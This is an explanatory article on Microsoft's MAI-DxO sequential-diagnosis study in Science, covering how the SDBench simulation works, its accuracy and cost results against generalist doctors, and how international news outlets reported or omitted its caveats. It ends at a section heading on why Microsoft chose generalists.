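# Press and expert reception of Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosis study in Science, October and November 2026

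## What did Microsoft publish in October 2026?

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is software that makes one language model act as a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. On 22 October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study in which Microsoft researchers gave MAI-DxO and practising doctors difficult medical cases to solve in a simulation. The software reached the right diagnosis more than twice as often as general physicians, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

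The paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, has fifteen authors, all of whom work at Microsoft. Harsha Nori and Mayank Daswani are listed first, and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, is also an author. In sequential diagnosis, which is how doctors ordinarily work, a doctor starts from a complaint, asks questions and orders tests, and uses each result to decide what to do next. Most earlier evaluations of language models in medicine instead gave the model a summary that already held the history, examination and test results, and asked it to pick an answer. Nori, Daswani and colleagues argued in a 2025 preprint, which has the same title and authors as the journal paper, that such evaluations risk overstating a model's competence, because a model that fixes on its first idea, or would order every available test, may still do well on them.

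Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), appeared on the same day as the paper. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, summarised Microsoft's news for the South Korean site iNews24. Besides reporting the results, Microsoft said that it would give researchers the simulation's evaluation code and its method of estimating costs, that it had partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, and that it would bring its health research teams together under Microsoft AI. Suleyman called the result an important step towards medical superintelligence. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far outperforms people.

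### The simulation

The researchers named their simulation the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. It turns a written case report into an exchange between the diagnostician being tested, which can be a human doctor or an AI system, and two language models. The Gatekeeper model holds the case file and answers requests for information, and the Judge model scores the final diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues outline this process on the project's public web page, *SDBench*, and the 2025 preprint contains the full rules.

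Each case opens with a summary of two or three sentences that does not reveal the diagnosis. The diagnostician can then ask about the patient's history or examination, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis. Requests must be specific, so "CBC" (complete blood count) is a valid order but "blood work" is not.

Physicians wrote the Gatekeeper's rules, most of which limit what it can reveal, because it has the whole case file, including the diagnosis. It may share only what a clinician could have learned from the question asked or the test ordered. It does not interpret results or hint at a diagnosis, and it refuses vague requests. If a finding would settle the case by itself, the Gatekeeper releases it only when the diagnostician orders the exact test that produces it.

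In early trials, doctors and models kept asking for information that the published case did not include, and the first version of the Gatekeeper replied that it was not available. This reply hinted that the request would not lead to the diagnosis, and it also discouraged sensible lines of enquiry. The researchers therefore changed the Gatekeeper to invent a realistic result, consistent with the rest of the case, without signalling that it was invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, some taken from the case and some invented. They flagged eight as possibly problematic and, after discussing them, decided that none had leaked the diagnosis.

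The Judge compares the final diagnosis with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5, using a rubric that physicians wrote. A 5 means that the two are clinically identical, or that the submitted diagnosis is a more specific version of the right one. A 4 means that the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off, so treatment would stay largely the same. A 3 means that the general category is right but the diagnosis contains an error serious enough to change the patient's further tests or outlook. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct, and the study's accuracy figures are the share of cases that received them.

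The Judge is also a language model, so in-house physicians independently graded 112 diagnoses for the preprint, half from MAI-DxO and half from human doctors. In five cases they disagreed with the Judge about whether the diagnosis was correct, and in four of those they thought the Judge had been too strict.

SDBench also estimates the cost of the simulated medical care in each case, excluding the cost of running the AI. Consecutive questions count as one doctor's visit, priced at a flat $300, until the diagnostician orders a test. Software translates each test into the standard billing codes that American hospitals use and looks up the price in a table that a large US health system published in 2023. The software found a matching code for more than 98% of requests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.

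### The panel inside MAI-DxO

MAI-DxO is one of the diagnosticians that can sit this test. It is a layer of instructions on top of an existing language model, the base model, and it leaves the inside of that model unchanged. The base model plays five characters in turn:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and revises the probabilities after every new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round, looking for those that best separate the leading candidates.
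- Dr. Challenger is the devil's advocate, whose job is to point out contradictory evidence and propose tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones with little to offer.
- Dr. Checklist does silent quality control, such as making sure that the tests have valid names.

After this debate, the panel agrees on one of the three moves SDBench allows. It commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold.

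The preprint covers five versions of the system, which differ in how much they may spend. The cheapest answers from the opening summary alone. Another can ask questions but cannot order tests. A third works to a budget and can cancel a test after seeing its price, and a fourth has no spending limit. The most expensive version, the ensemble, runs several panels separately on the same case and has one more panel choose the final diagnosis from their answers.

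### One case from start to finish

The preprint includes a complete transcript of MAI-DxO working through one case. The researchers ran the case on 26 June 2025, the day the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it. The transcript marks which of the Gatekeeper's replies came from the case file and which were synthetic, but doctors and models working on a case never see those marks.

The opening summary described a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Doctors had found thickened soft tissue behind her abdominal organs, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels.

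MAI-DxO began with five broad questions, about the patient's main complaints, how they had developed, other symptoms, medicines and past procedures. The Gatekeeper replied from the case file that she had been breathless on exertion for two months, needed three pillows to sleep, and had been unusually thirsty and passing a lot of urine. Its list of her medicines was synthetic and included desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine output, which she had started eight days before.

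The next five questions covered joint and eye symptoms, work and travel, smoking and drinking, and family history. In the third round, MAI-DxO generated a question about why she was taking desmopressin. The synthetic reply was that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone problem that makes the body lose water. The reply to a question about earlier scans came from the real file. Imaging had found extensive thickening around both kidneys and along the aorta, and a bulky head of the pancreas.

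Only then did the panel turn to tests. It listed three candidates:

1. IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes scar-like swelling in organs
2. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in tissue
3. lymphoma

Dr. Challenger noted that signs of disease in the bones would make Erdheim-Chester more likely, but agreed that a blood test for IgG4 should come first because it was quicker and cheaper. Dr. Test-Chooser added routine blood counts and two markers of inflammation. Dr. Stewardship approved the order because it had no duplicates and every item was cheap.

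The IgG4 level, also a synthetic result, was normal. The inflammation markers, which came from the case file, were high. IgG4-related disease dropped from first place to third, and Erdheim-Chester disease moved to first. The panel then ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones, and a test of the biopsy for a mutation in the BRAF gene. The biopsy and X-ray results, both synthetic, fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. The mutation test, which was in the case file, was positive.

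MAI-DxO submitted a diagnosis of Erdheim-Chester disease, and repeated it after an automatic prompt to consider whether it was sure and whether any further test might help. This matched the published diagnosis, which earns a 5 on the Judge's rubric, so the case counts as solved. The case took fifteen questions and six test orders. Nine of the Gatekeeper's 21 replies came from the case file, and the other twelve were synthetic. All fifteen questions came before the first test, so they count as a single $300 visit.

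*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, retells an example from the *Science* paper. A patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, working without the panel, focused on nerve disease, ordered test after test, and settled on a combination of factors that missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's past gastric bypass and a diet with very little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy. Dr. Challenger's role is to catch mistakes like GPT-5's. According to 凤凰网, the researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, were sometimes misled by a first impression when they worked alone.

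### The cases and the doctors

The study has two sets of cases. The journal cases are 304 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a long-running series in which doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital work through a difficult case before the diagnosis is revealed. The preprint used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025. Some had familiar diagnoses, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, and others had very rare ones, such as a hormonally active tumour that caused low blood sugar in a newborn.

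The emergency cases are new in the *Science* paper. They come from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records with identifying details removed. Nori and colleagues describe them as closer in form to discharge summaries, the notes a hospital writes when a patient leaves. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), the emergency part of the collection, covers about 425,000 emergency department stays at Beth Israel Deaconess between 2011 and 2019. Beth Israel Deaconess is also Microsoft's partner for the planned patient study.

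The doctors in the comparison were generalists (primary care doctors and general internal medicine physicians), and each worked alone. Whether generalists were the right comparison became one of the main disputes about the study. On the journal cases, unaided doctors had no reference material, while aided doctors could use textbooks and internet search.

According to the preprint, the doctors in its study typed questions and orders into a chat window and got replies from the same Gatekeeper as the AI. They had no limit on time or on the number of tests, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right. On average, they spent just under twelve minutes on a case, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests.

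### The main results

The table has the accuracy figures that Microsoft announced, rounded to whole percentages, as 박 reported them.

| Cases | Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Journal cases | MAI-DxO | 83% |
| Journal cases | Aided doctors | 36% |
| Journal cases | Unaided doctors | 22% |
| Emergency cases | MAI-DxO | 80% |
| Emergency cases | Doctors | 47% |

MAI-DxO did about equally well on both sets of cases. The doctors did better on the emergency cases than either group of doctors had done on the journal cases, so MAI-DxO's lead was smaller, at 33 percentage points compared with 47 over the aided doctors on the journal cases. Microsoft also said that MAI-DxO lowered the estimated cost of reaching a diagnosis, though this depends heavily on the base model and the version of the system.

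### What changed since the 2025 preprint

Microsoft first presented MAI-DxO in June 2025, in the preprint and in a Microsoft AI post, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. The ensemble version running on o3 had the top score then, 85.5%, while 21 doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20%.

Those 21 doctors had a median of twelve years' experience, and seventeen of them worked in primary care. They all worked unaided. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines and other online sources because the original journal cases are on the internet, where a doctor could have found the answer, and because some search engines now show AI-written summaries. The doctors worked only on the 56 most recent cases, which the researchers had kept hidden from the team developing MAI-DxO until its design was final. Most of the 56 were also too new to have been in the language models' training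 data. The best doctor got 41% right.

In the preprint's limitations section, Microsoft's researchers conceded that doctors in practice can look things up, and that hard journal cases do not resemble typical patients. The *Science* paper addresses these points at least partly by adding aided doctors and emergency cases. It also adds GPT-5, which was not among the fifteen models in the preprint. MAI-DxO's headline accuracy is slightly lower than in 2025, and unaided doctors' accuracy is slightly higher.

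The other change is that outsiders can now run the test themselves. In 2025 Microsoft was still submitting the work for peer review and exploring whether it could release SDBench. The code is now public, along with five invented cases for trying it out. To get the real cases, users need a licence from the *New England Journal of Medicine* for the journal cases, and must complete training and sign a data agreement for the emergency cases.

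## How did news outlets report the study?

Two reports from 22 October, the day the paper came out, contain most of what later articles repeated. One was a Reuters wire story, which news outlets around the world can reprint, and the other was an article on TechCrunch, an American technology news site. Both reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as generalist doctors. Of the two, only TechCrunch reported that the test was a simulation, that it left out the specialists who normally handle such cases, and that much of the accuracy came from the underlying language models.

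Over the next ten days, outlets in at least nine countries reprinted, translated or rewrote the news. Which of the study's limits readers learned about depended heavily on the outlet, and sometimes on whether they read past the headline.

### Reuters and its reprints

In her Reuters headline, Nancy Lapid wrote only that Microsoft has developed a tool that can diagnose "sequentially" like a doctor. She saved the accuracy claim for her first sentence, where she attributed it to Microsoft's researchers. She spent most of the story explaining how the orchestrator decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to revise its ideas.

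Lapid quotes two Microsoft employees: Dominic King, the corporate vice president in charge of Microsoft AI's health unit, and Harsha Nori, the paper's first author. She gives no accuracy percentages for the doctors or MAI-DxO, but she specifies that the doctors in her "more than twice" comparison could use textbooks and the internet, which several later headlines omitted. She adds that the tool also beat doctors on scenarios from a database of emergency admissions, and that its diagnostic work cost less than theirs.

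The reporter never tells readers that the whole test was a simulation. She uses the word "simulated" only to describe the panel of experts inside the AI. A careful reader might guess from "medical dilemmas" and "scenarios" that the researchers used case files, but the opening sentence describes a tool that "diagnoses patients". She also doesn't mention that the test included no specialists, or name the language models that MAI-DxO ran on.

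In the Reuters story, only King complained about unrealistic testing, and he was talking about earlier research. He said AI now gets full marks on multiple-choice questions, but "that's not real-world", because no patient had ever come to him with a neat summary. SDBench doesn't use patients either, and the Gatekeeper answers the questions instead.

Lapid comes closest to mentioning this gap in her last paragraph, where she reports that the researchers will next test how well the tool can triage patients in emergency department waiting rooms at Beth Israel Deaconess. This implies that the hospital test has not happened yet, but she does not say so.

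Many outlets republished the Reuters story without adding what it had left out. 93.3 The Drive, a classic hits radio station in Peoria, Illinois, posted the full text on its website on 22 October. The Utah news site KSL.com ran the story under the same headline, as did the South African site Daily Maverick on 23 October. KSL.com illustrated it with a file photo of a Microsoft logo and a keyboard. Daily Maverick used a picture of a robotic woman, with a caption about AI deepening misogyny and automating gendered abuse. The caption is unrelated to the study and appears to be left over from an opinion piece.

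Some outlets published their own articles that resemble the wire story. Revell (2026) wrote *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* for the American channel Fox Business on 23 October. His headline specifies the kind of doctor and the kind of case, and attributes the claim to Microsoft. The page's second title, for browser tabs and search results, is "Microsoft AI tool diagnoses complex cases twice as well as doctors", which omits both "generalist" and "Microsoft says". The article's short summary is close to Lapid's first sentence, except that Lapid wrote that researchers "say" the tool was more than twice as accurate, while the summary has the tool "proving" it.

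Τσαϊλάρη (2026), in *Εργαλείο τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της Microsoft διαγιγνώσκει ασθένειες με διπλάσια ακρίβεια*, reported in the Greek edition of HuffPost that a Microsoft tool diagnoses illnesses with twice the accuracy of doctors. The headline does not mention general physicians or complex cases, but the line below it mentions both.

HuffPost also put an AI-generated summary above the article, with a warning that such summaries can contain errors or omissions. One of its four points is that using the model in diagnosis helps limit costs compared with doctors' traditional methods. Those costs were estimates from the simulation, and no hospital has yet saved money. The summary uses the Greek word for "simulates" only to explain that the tool imitates how doctors reach a diagnosis. As in the Reuters story, readers aren't told that the test itself was a simulation.

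### TechCrunch's additional caveats

On 24 October, the news site InternetUA published a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article (Сизов, 2026). *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* keeps TechCrunch's interviews and one of its charts. The headline attributes to Microsoft the claim that its AI is better than doctors at diagnosing complex cases, and the first sentence makes clear that the comparison took place in a simulation. The article then reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials scored 36%. It follows these figures with the caveat that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and that the study did not include them.

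The article also breaks the results down by base model, which Reuters did not do. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the journal cases, and adding MAI-DxO raised the score by only about four percentage points. Yusuf Yeşil, a physician who runs a website about medical AI, had highlighted the same result on 22 October in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026). He wrote just below the headline that the foundational models "still do the heavy lifting". His headline is also one of the most exact, since it includes both the generalists and the hard cases.

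The Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article also includes a good deal of business background. Google and OpenAI have made similar claims about AI and doctors. Microsoft already sells dictation and radiology tools to clinicians and sees MAI-DxO as an extension of that work. It is also training a healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and plans to release it next year.

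Despite this extra material, the only people in the article are still from Microsoft: King, an unnamed spokesperson, and Mustafa Suleyman. Nobody from outside the company responds to Suleyman's forecasts. He expects that in 2027 the industry will be close to a breakthrough in predicting how a patient's medical record will develop, and that health models will become ten times more capable within two to three years.

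Сизов's article makes it easier than the Reuters story does to see that the study measured no patient outcomes. Сизов does not state this outright, but describes the planned hospital study, in which patients who agree to take part will receive their ordinary care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the human doctors. Сизов also mentions that earlier in October Google had published a study of its own diagnostic AI with real patients, from which a reader could infer that Microsoft's system had not yet reached that stage.

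The article does not give the unaided doctors' score on the journal cases or any doctors' score on the emergency cases, which would have helped readers judge the size of MAI-DxO's lead.

### Stronger headlines on 23 October

The boldest headline appeared early the next morning on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026) translates as "Microsoft's new AI crushed doctors in tests. The results are frightening". The headline does not fit well with the site's own summary of the article, which begins by asking whether AI could ever equal doctors and reports Suleyman's view that this may be possible within a few years.

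The Indian site ummid.com reported the largest number. Its headline, *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), compares the tool with doctors but does not specify which doctors or what kind of cases. The line below it specifies both and adds that Microsoft ran "controlled tests". A figure near four is only possible if the comparison is with doctors who had no reference materials, while Lapid's "more than twice" is based on doctors who had them.

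In South Korea, 박 covered the study for iNews24 under a headline that begins with "better than doctors" in quotation marks. The subheading puts MAI-DxO's accuracy at 3.7 times that of doctors in rare diseases and emergencies. The article's first sentence softens this to "up to" 3.7 times, and the article's figures support it for only one comparison, between MAI-DxO and unaided doctors on the journal cases. For the emergency cases, 박 gives 1.7 times. "Rare diseases" is also a loose description of the journal cases, since some had familiar diagnoses.

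박 ends the article with a caveat credited to the American site TechCrunch. The doctors in the comparison were internists and general practitioners, but in real hospitals specialists or joint teams diagnose cases this difficult. The Korean site published the point within a day of TechCrunch.

박 never calls the test a simulation, which was TechCrunch's other main caveat. The article describes Microsoft's work on the 304 journal cases as "clinical validation" (임상 검증), which readers may well take to mean a trial with patients. 박 does give some clues that it wasn't one, describing SDBench as a conversational measure of diagnosis and explaining that the cases came from a medical journal. But readers of the Korean article have to deduce that the test was a simulation, which the Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article mentions in its first sentence.

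### More cautious reports from 24 October

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) does not mention doctors in its headline, unlike the Polish and Indian articles. The subheading states that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes, and the article explains that the scores do not show whether MAI-DxO would improve decisions or patients' health in a hospital.

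EconoTimes also words its report carefully when it says that MAI-DxO found the "expected" diagnosis, which reminds readers that the Judge compared answers with a key. It gives the scores of both aided and unaided doctors, notes that there were no specialist teams, and explains that the journal cases and emergency cases belong to one benchmark, not separate studies. It attributes the results to Microsoft and quotes nobody inside or outside the company.

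The French technology site Begeek published *DxO* (2026) on the same day. The site claimed only "promising results" in its headline, and its article is close to TechCrunch's but doesn't name TechCrunch. It includes the same journal-case scores, caveat about specialists, comparisons between models, Mayo Clinic project and planned hospital study. It also labels the cases as simulated in the box of key points at the top.

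The tone, however, is Begeek's own. The article opens with the shortage of medical expertise, which King had described to TechCrunch as the biggest problem in healthcare, and which the writer considers a clever sales argument for Microsoft. After quoting Suleyman's phrase about medical superintelligence, the writer adds "Rien que ça" (roughly "no less"). In discussing how much MAI-DxO contributes, the writer calls the base model's raw ability the "boss final", a video game term for the last and toughest opponent. The article includes no comment from an outside doctor or researcher.

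On 27 October, International Business Times UK again paired a broad headline with a more careful subheading in *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). The rest of the headline compares the system with "real doctors". The doctors in the experiment were real, but the site explains in the subheading that the research used simulations instead of consultations with real patients, and that the lower testing costs were estimates.

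Fox News mentioned the simulation in its headline, *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). The article is from CyberGuy, Kurt Knutsson's consumer technology column, and the radio station WFMD in Frederick, Maryland, posted it on 1 November. It opens by asking readers whether they have ever left a doctor's appointment with more questions than answers, then gives the same two scores as TechCrunch. It warns of "an important catch": the research took place in a simulation, and the doctors were not specialists working together. TechCrunch had placed the same two caveats near the top of its article. In the Fox article, they come just before a plug for a free online class about travelling smarter.

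### The reports compared

The table shows which limits each report spelled out. The Fox News row covers the column's headline and opening.

| Outlet | Date | Accuracy claim | Calls the test a simulation | Notes that specialists were absent | States that the study did not establish patient outcomes | Quotes an independent expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 22 October | More than twice as accurate as general physicians | No | No | No, but describes the next study | No |
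| TechCrunch, in Сизов's version | 22 October (Ukrainian version 24 October) | 83% against 36% | Yes | Yes | No, but describes the planned study | No |
| iNews24 (박) | 23 October | Up to 3.7 times as accurate as doctors | No | Yes, crediting TechCrunch | No, but mentions the hospital study | No |
| EconoTimes | 24 October | 83% against 36% and 22% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Begeek | 24 October | 83% against 36% | Yes | Yes | No, but describes the planned study | No |
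| Fox News | 1 November | 83% against 36% | Yes | Yes | Not in the opening | Not in the opening |

Every outlet in the table except Reuters included the caveat about the absence of specialists, which is easy to explain in a sentence, as TechCrunch had done on the first day. Far fewer said explicitly that evidence about patients' health was lacking. Most writers covered this as Lapid did, by mentioning that a hospital study would come next. That is accurate, but it presents the missing evidence as Microsoft's next planned step, while EconoTimes presents it as a limit on what the existing scores mean.

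The last column matters because Microsoft built the system, designed and ran the test, and wrote the paper. Journalists often ask an outside researcher to comment on a study, and that person might have raised any of the other limits in the table. Without an outside researcher, the caveats in these reports came from the journalists' own reading or from other journalists.

### Costs and the hospital study

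Outlets agreed fairly well on the accuracy scores but described the savings differently. Reuters reported that diagnosis cost less with MAI-DxO than with human doctors. According to 박, Microsoft put the estimated cost at a half or a third of that of existing systems. EconoTimes reported that a version of MAI-DxO tuned for low cost scored 81% on the journal cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems in the comparison. The Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article compared MAI-DxO with GPT-5 working alone, at about $8,400 per case, and put the saving at about $3,000. These accounts do not contradict one another, because they compare MAI-DxO with different things.

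Сизов's version also wrongly defines the cost as the estimated price of running the AI on each case, when the figure covers simulated visits and tests. A reader who believed this would conclude that one diagnosis from GPT-5 costs $8,400 in computing. The error may have come from the translation. Begeek converts the same figure to about €7,700 without explaining it, so its readers could easily make the same assumption. EconoTimes and International Business Times UK specify that the estimates are for tests.

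Accounts also differ on whether the hospital study has begun. EconoTimes and Reuters describe it as a future study, and EconoTimes notes that Microsoft gave no start date. 박 reports that Microsoft has already begun clinical research with real patients. Begeek announces under its headline that the real test "starts now" but uses the future tense in the article.

Begeek also reversed the point of one of King's remarks. In the Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, King argues that the technology is ready for evaluation in real conditions, and invites readers to imagine the range of problems that arrive at a Boston emergency department on a Friday night. Begeek ends with the same Friday night, without mentioning King, but uses it to warn that benchmarks are fine but an emergency department is different.

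## Was the system twice or four times as accurate as doctors?

Both figures are roughly right for the journal cases, where MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as aided doctors and almost four times as accurate as unaided doctors. On the emergency cases, it was less than twice as accurate. Journalists whose headlines disagreed had mostly used the same results but compared the system with different groups of doctors.

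### Three ways to express the lead

The table shows MAI-DxO's lead over each group of doctors, with the 2025 result for comparison. The last column is the doctors' error rate divided by MAI-DxO's.

| Comparison | MAI-DxO correct | Doctors correct | Ratio | Gap in percentage points | Doctors' errors for each MAI-DxO error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided doctors, journal cases | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47 | 3.8 |
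| Unaided doctors, journal cases | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 | 4.6 |
| Doctors, emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 34 | 2.7 |
| Unaided doctors, 2025 preprint | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 66 | 5.5 |

The "more than twice" in the Reuters story is the 2.3 in the top row. The "up to 4 times" in ummid.com's headline is the 3.8 below it, rounded up. 박 gave 3.7 for the same comparison, which is also defensible because a score that rounds to 22% could be anything from 21.5% to 22.5%, giving a ratio of about 3.7 to 3.9.

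Ratios depend heavily on the doctors' score. Nobody can get more than 100% right, so the highest possible ratio was about 4.5 against the unaided doctors and only 2.1 on the emergency cases. MAI-DxO's ratio was lower on the emergency cases almost entirely because the doctors did better. A ratio also doesn't show how often anyone was right, since a system that solved 4% of cases would be twice as accurate as a doctor who solved 2%.

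The gap in percentage points is easier to picture. In 100 journal cases, MAI-DxO would solve about 47 more than an aided doctor. But the gap doesn't show the starting point. Going from 36% to 83% is the same gain in points as going from 50% to 97%, which would nearly eliminate mistakes.

Readers told that MAI-DxO is twice as accurate as a doctor can easily forget that it was wrong in about one in six journal cases and one in five emergency cases. The aided doctors were wrong in 64% of the journal cases, nearly four times as often as MAI-DxO. Headline writers could therefore have used "four times" even for the comparison with aided doctors, by counting errors instead of correct diagnoses.

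Error rates weight all wrong answers equally, though. A diagnosis with one serious mistake counts the same as a completely incorrect one, which, according to Nori and colleagues' rubric, would probably lead to harmful care.

These average scores don't show whether MAI-DxO and the doctors failed on the same cases. The doctors might have missed every case that MAI-DxO missed, or solved many of them. This matters a great deal if doctors are going to work with the system.

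### The earlier "four times"

Microsoft AI had already announced in 2025 that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the journal cases, a rate "more than four times higher" than that of experienced physicians. The comparison came from dividing the system's 85.5% by the physicians' 20%, which gives 4.3. In *Fortune*, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times* (Mikhail, 2025) repeated the claim in its headline, comparing the tool simply with "doctors". The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* added "Is it right?" to its headline.

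A second "four times" appears in the abstract of the 2025 preprint, where Nori and colleagues described the 80% accuracy of a cheaper version of MAI-DxO as "four times higher" than the doctors' 20%. They meant four times as high. Taken literally, "four times higher" than 20% would be 100%.

The ratio in most reports fell from "four times" in 2025 to "more than twice" in 2026 because Microsoft had added aided doctors to the study and most journalists compared the system with them. The accuracy of the system and of doctors had otherwise changed little. The closest 2026 equivalent of the old 4.3 ratio is 3.8.

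The 2025 ratio compared the AI's score on all 304 journal cases with the doctors' score on only the newest 56. According to Nori and colleagues, AI systems tended to do better on those 56 cases than on the full set, so comparing scores on the same cases would probably have given the AI a slightly larger lead.

### How much did textbooks and the internet help?

The main complaint about the 2025 comparison was that the doctors had to work from memory. In *AI vs doctors*, an article on the BMJ's blog site, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that the study restricted doctors' access to the textbooks, imaging resources, colleagues and real-time feedback they ordinarily rely on. They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions.

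Critics were right that working from memory had held the doctors back. In the *Science* paper, doctors with textbooks and internet search solved 36% of the journal cases, nearly two-thirds more than the 22% solved by doctors without them. But this 14-point difference is less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between unaided doctors and MAI-DxO. If the two groups of doctors were otherwise similar, lack of reference material explains only a small part of the AI's lead.

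The aided doctors' score may even be too high. The 2025 ban on searching was meant to keep doctors from finding the original cases online. Any aided doctor who did find one would have raised the group's score and made MAI-DxO's lead look smaller than it was.

Textbooks and search didn't address the other problems Carvalho and colleagues listed. The aided doctors still worked alone. They could order a scan, but the Gatekeeper replied in words, so doctors who were good at reading scans couldn't use that skill. They also couldn't try a treatment and see how the patient responded, which is one way doctors get feedback on an uncertain diagnosis.

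The objection that 21 doctors were too few is weaker. They made 764 diagnoses, and if those had been independent, the margin of error around the 20% average would have been about three percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because the same few people diagnosed the same 56 cases, but it would have to be many times wider to account for a 66-point lead. Even the best doctor, at 41%, scored less than half as high as MAI-DxO. The small sample is a better reason to doubt that these doctors were typical of generalists everywhere.

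### The missing specialists

TechCrunch's caveat about the absence of specialists and teams is harder to answer, because being able to search the internet does not give a family doctor a haematologist's expertise.

Microsoft's own researchers had made much the same point in the preprint a year earlier. Nori and colleagues called it unrealistic to expect any single doctor to master the full range of these cases. They gave the example of a patient with a complex, undiagnosed cancer, for whom a primary care doctor's job is to form initial ideas and refer the patient to the right cancer specialist, who oversees the advanced tests and reaches the final diagnosis.

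Doctors in SDBench cannot refer the patient or ask a colleague. A generalist who recognised a probable cancer but could not identify the type would have done the most important part of the job, yet the Judge would most likely give that answer a 3 or less, which counts as wrong in the study. The doctors' low scores therefore don't mean that they would have mishandled 64% of these patients, because in many of those cases the right decision might have been to send the patient to someone else.

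The most serious problem with the "twice as accurate" claim is that the simulation measures whether a generalist can finish a difficult case alone, which health systems don't normally ask generalists to do. This affects what the doctors' score means as well as how high it is.

Comparing the system with individual specialists instead of generalists wouldn't necessarily be fairer. A cardiologist would probably do well on the heart cases and badly on many others, and it's often unclear at first which specialist a patient needs. The patient with scurvy, whose weak legs and falls led GPT-5 to investigate nerve disease, might well have seen a neurologist first.

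A better comparison would be a generalist who can call on specialists, as in a hospital. Doctors had already diagnosed every journal case, since otherwise the Judge would have no published answer to use. This suggests that 36% is a poor estimate of what doctors can achieve together. Hospital teams still may not score 100%, because a case that nobody solved is unlikely to become a teaching case. Nori and colleagues asked whether to compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams, but left the question open.

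### Did the test itself hold the doctors back?

Other features of the experiment could have lowered the doctors' scores. The detailed figures on how the doctors worked come from the 2025 preprint, so they describe the unaided doctors in that version of the study.

The comparison seems unfair because each doctor worked alone, with nobody to point out a mistake, while MAI-DxO imitates a team. But the imitation team is not the main reason for the AI's lead. In 2025, Nori and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a short prompt and no panel, and it scored 49%, more than the best human doctor. Real colleagues would still probably have helped the doctors by bringing knowledge they lacked, whereas the five characters in MAI-DxO all draw on one model's knowledge.

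**The doctors typed questions instead of seeing a patient.** Doctors are used to examining people, but here they had to ask for each finding in a chat window, in text, which is how language models normally work. The patient with scurvy had bruises and missing teeth, which a doctor in the same room could notice without thinking to ask. Nori and colleagues described the Gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient and compared questioning it to looking through a medical record. This setup gave the doctors and the AI the same access to information, but it left out skills that only the doctors had. Every doctor used the same interface, so the experiment cannot show how many points higher they would have scored in person.

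The doctors averaged less than twelve minutes per case, although they had no time limit. Nori and colleagues had asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which may have encouraged them to hurry. Each doctor completed an average of 36 cases, or roughly seven hours of difficult diagnoses, with no feedback and no patient's health at stake. A doctor with a real patient could come back to a puzzling case the next day.

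Some evidence suggests that more effort would have helped the doctors. In the preprint, accuracy tended to rise with spending on tests, among doctors as well as AI systems. The doctors may have stopped too early, or better doctors may simply have known which further tests to order. But higher spending can't explain the whole gap. The doctors' tests and visits cost an estimated average of $2,963 per case, while one version of MAI-DxO scored 79.9% at $2,396 per case.

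Most of the doctors worked in primary care, and few family doctors will ever see a newborn with a hormonally active tumour. The doctors did better on the emergency cases, which suggests that their accuracy depends heavily on the type of case, so a ratio from the journal cases can't be assumed to hold for medicine in general.

Most of these problems likely lowered the doctors' scores, so the scores probably underestimate how well the same doctors could do at work. A better interface and more time seem unlikely to close a 47-point gap on their own. Access to specialists could make a much bigger difference, but the study doesn't estimate how much.

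### Why did Microsoft choose generalists?

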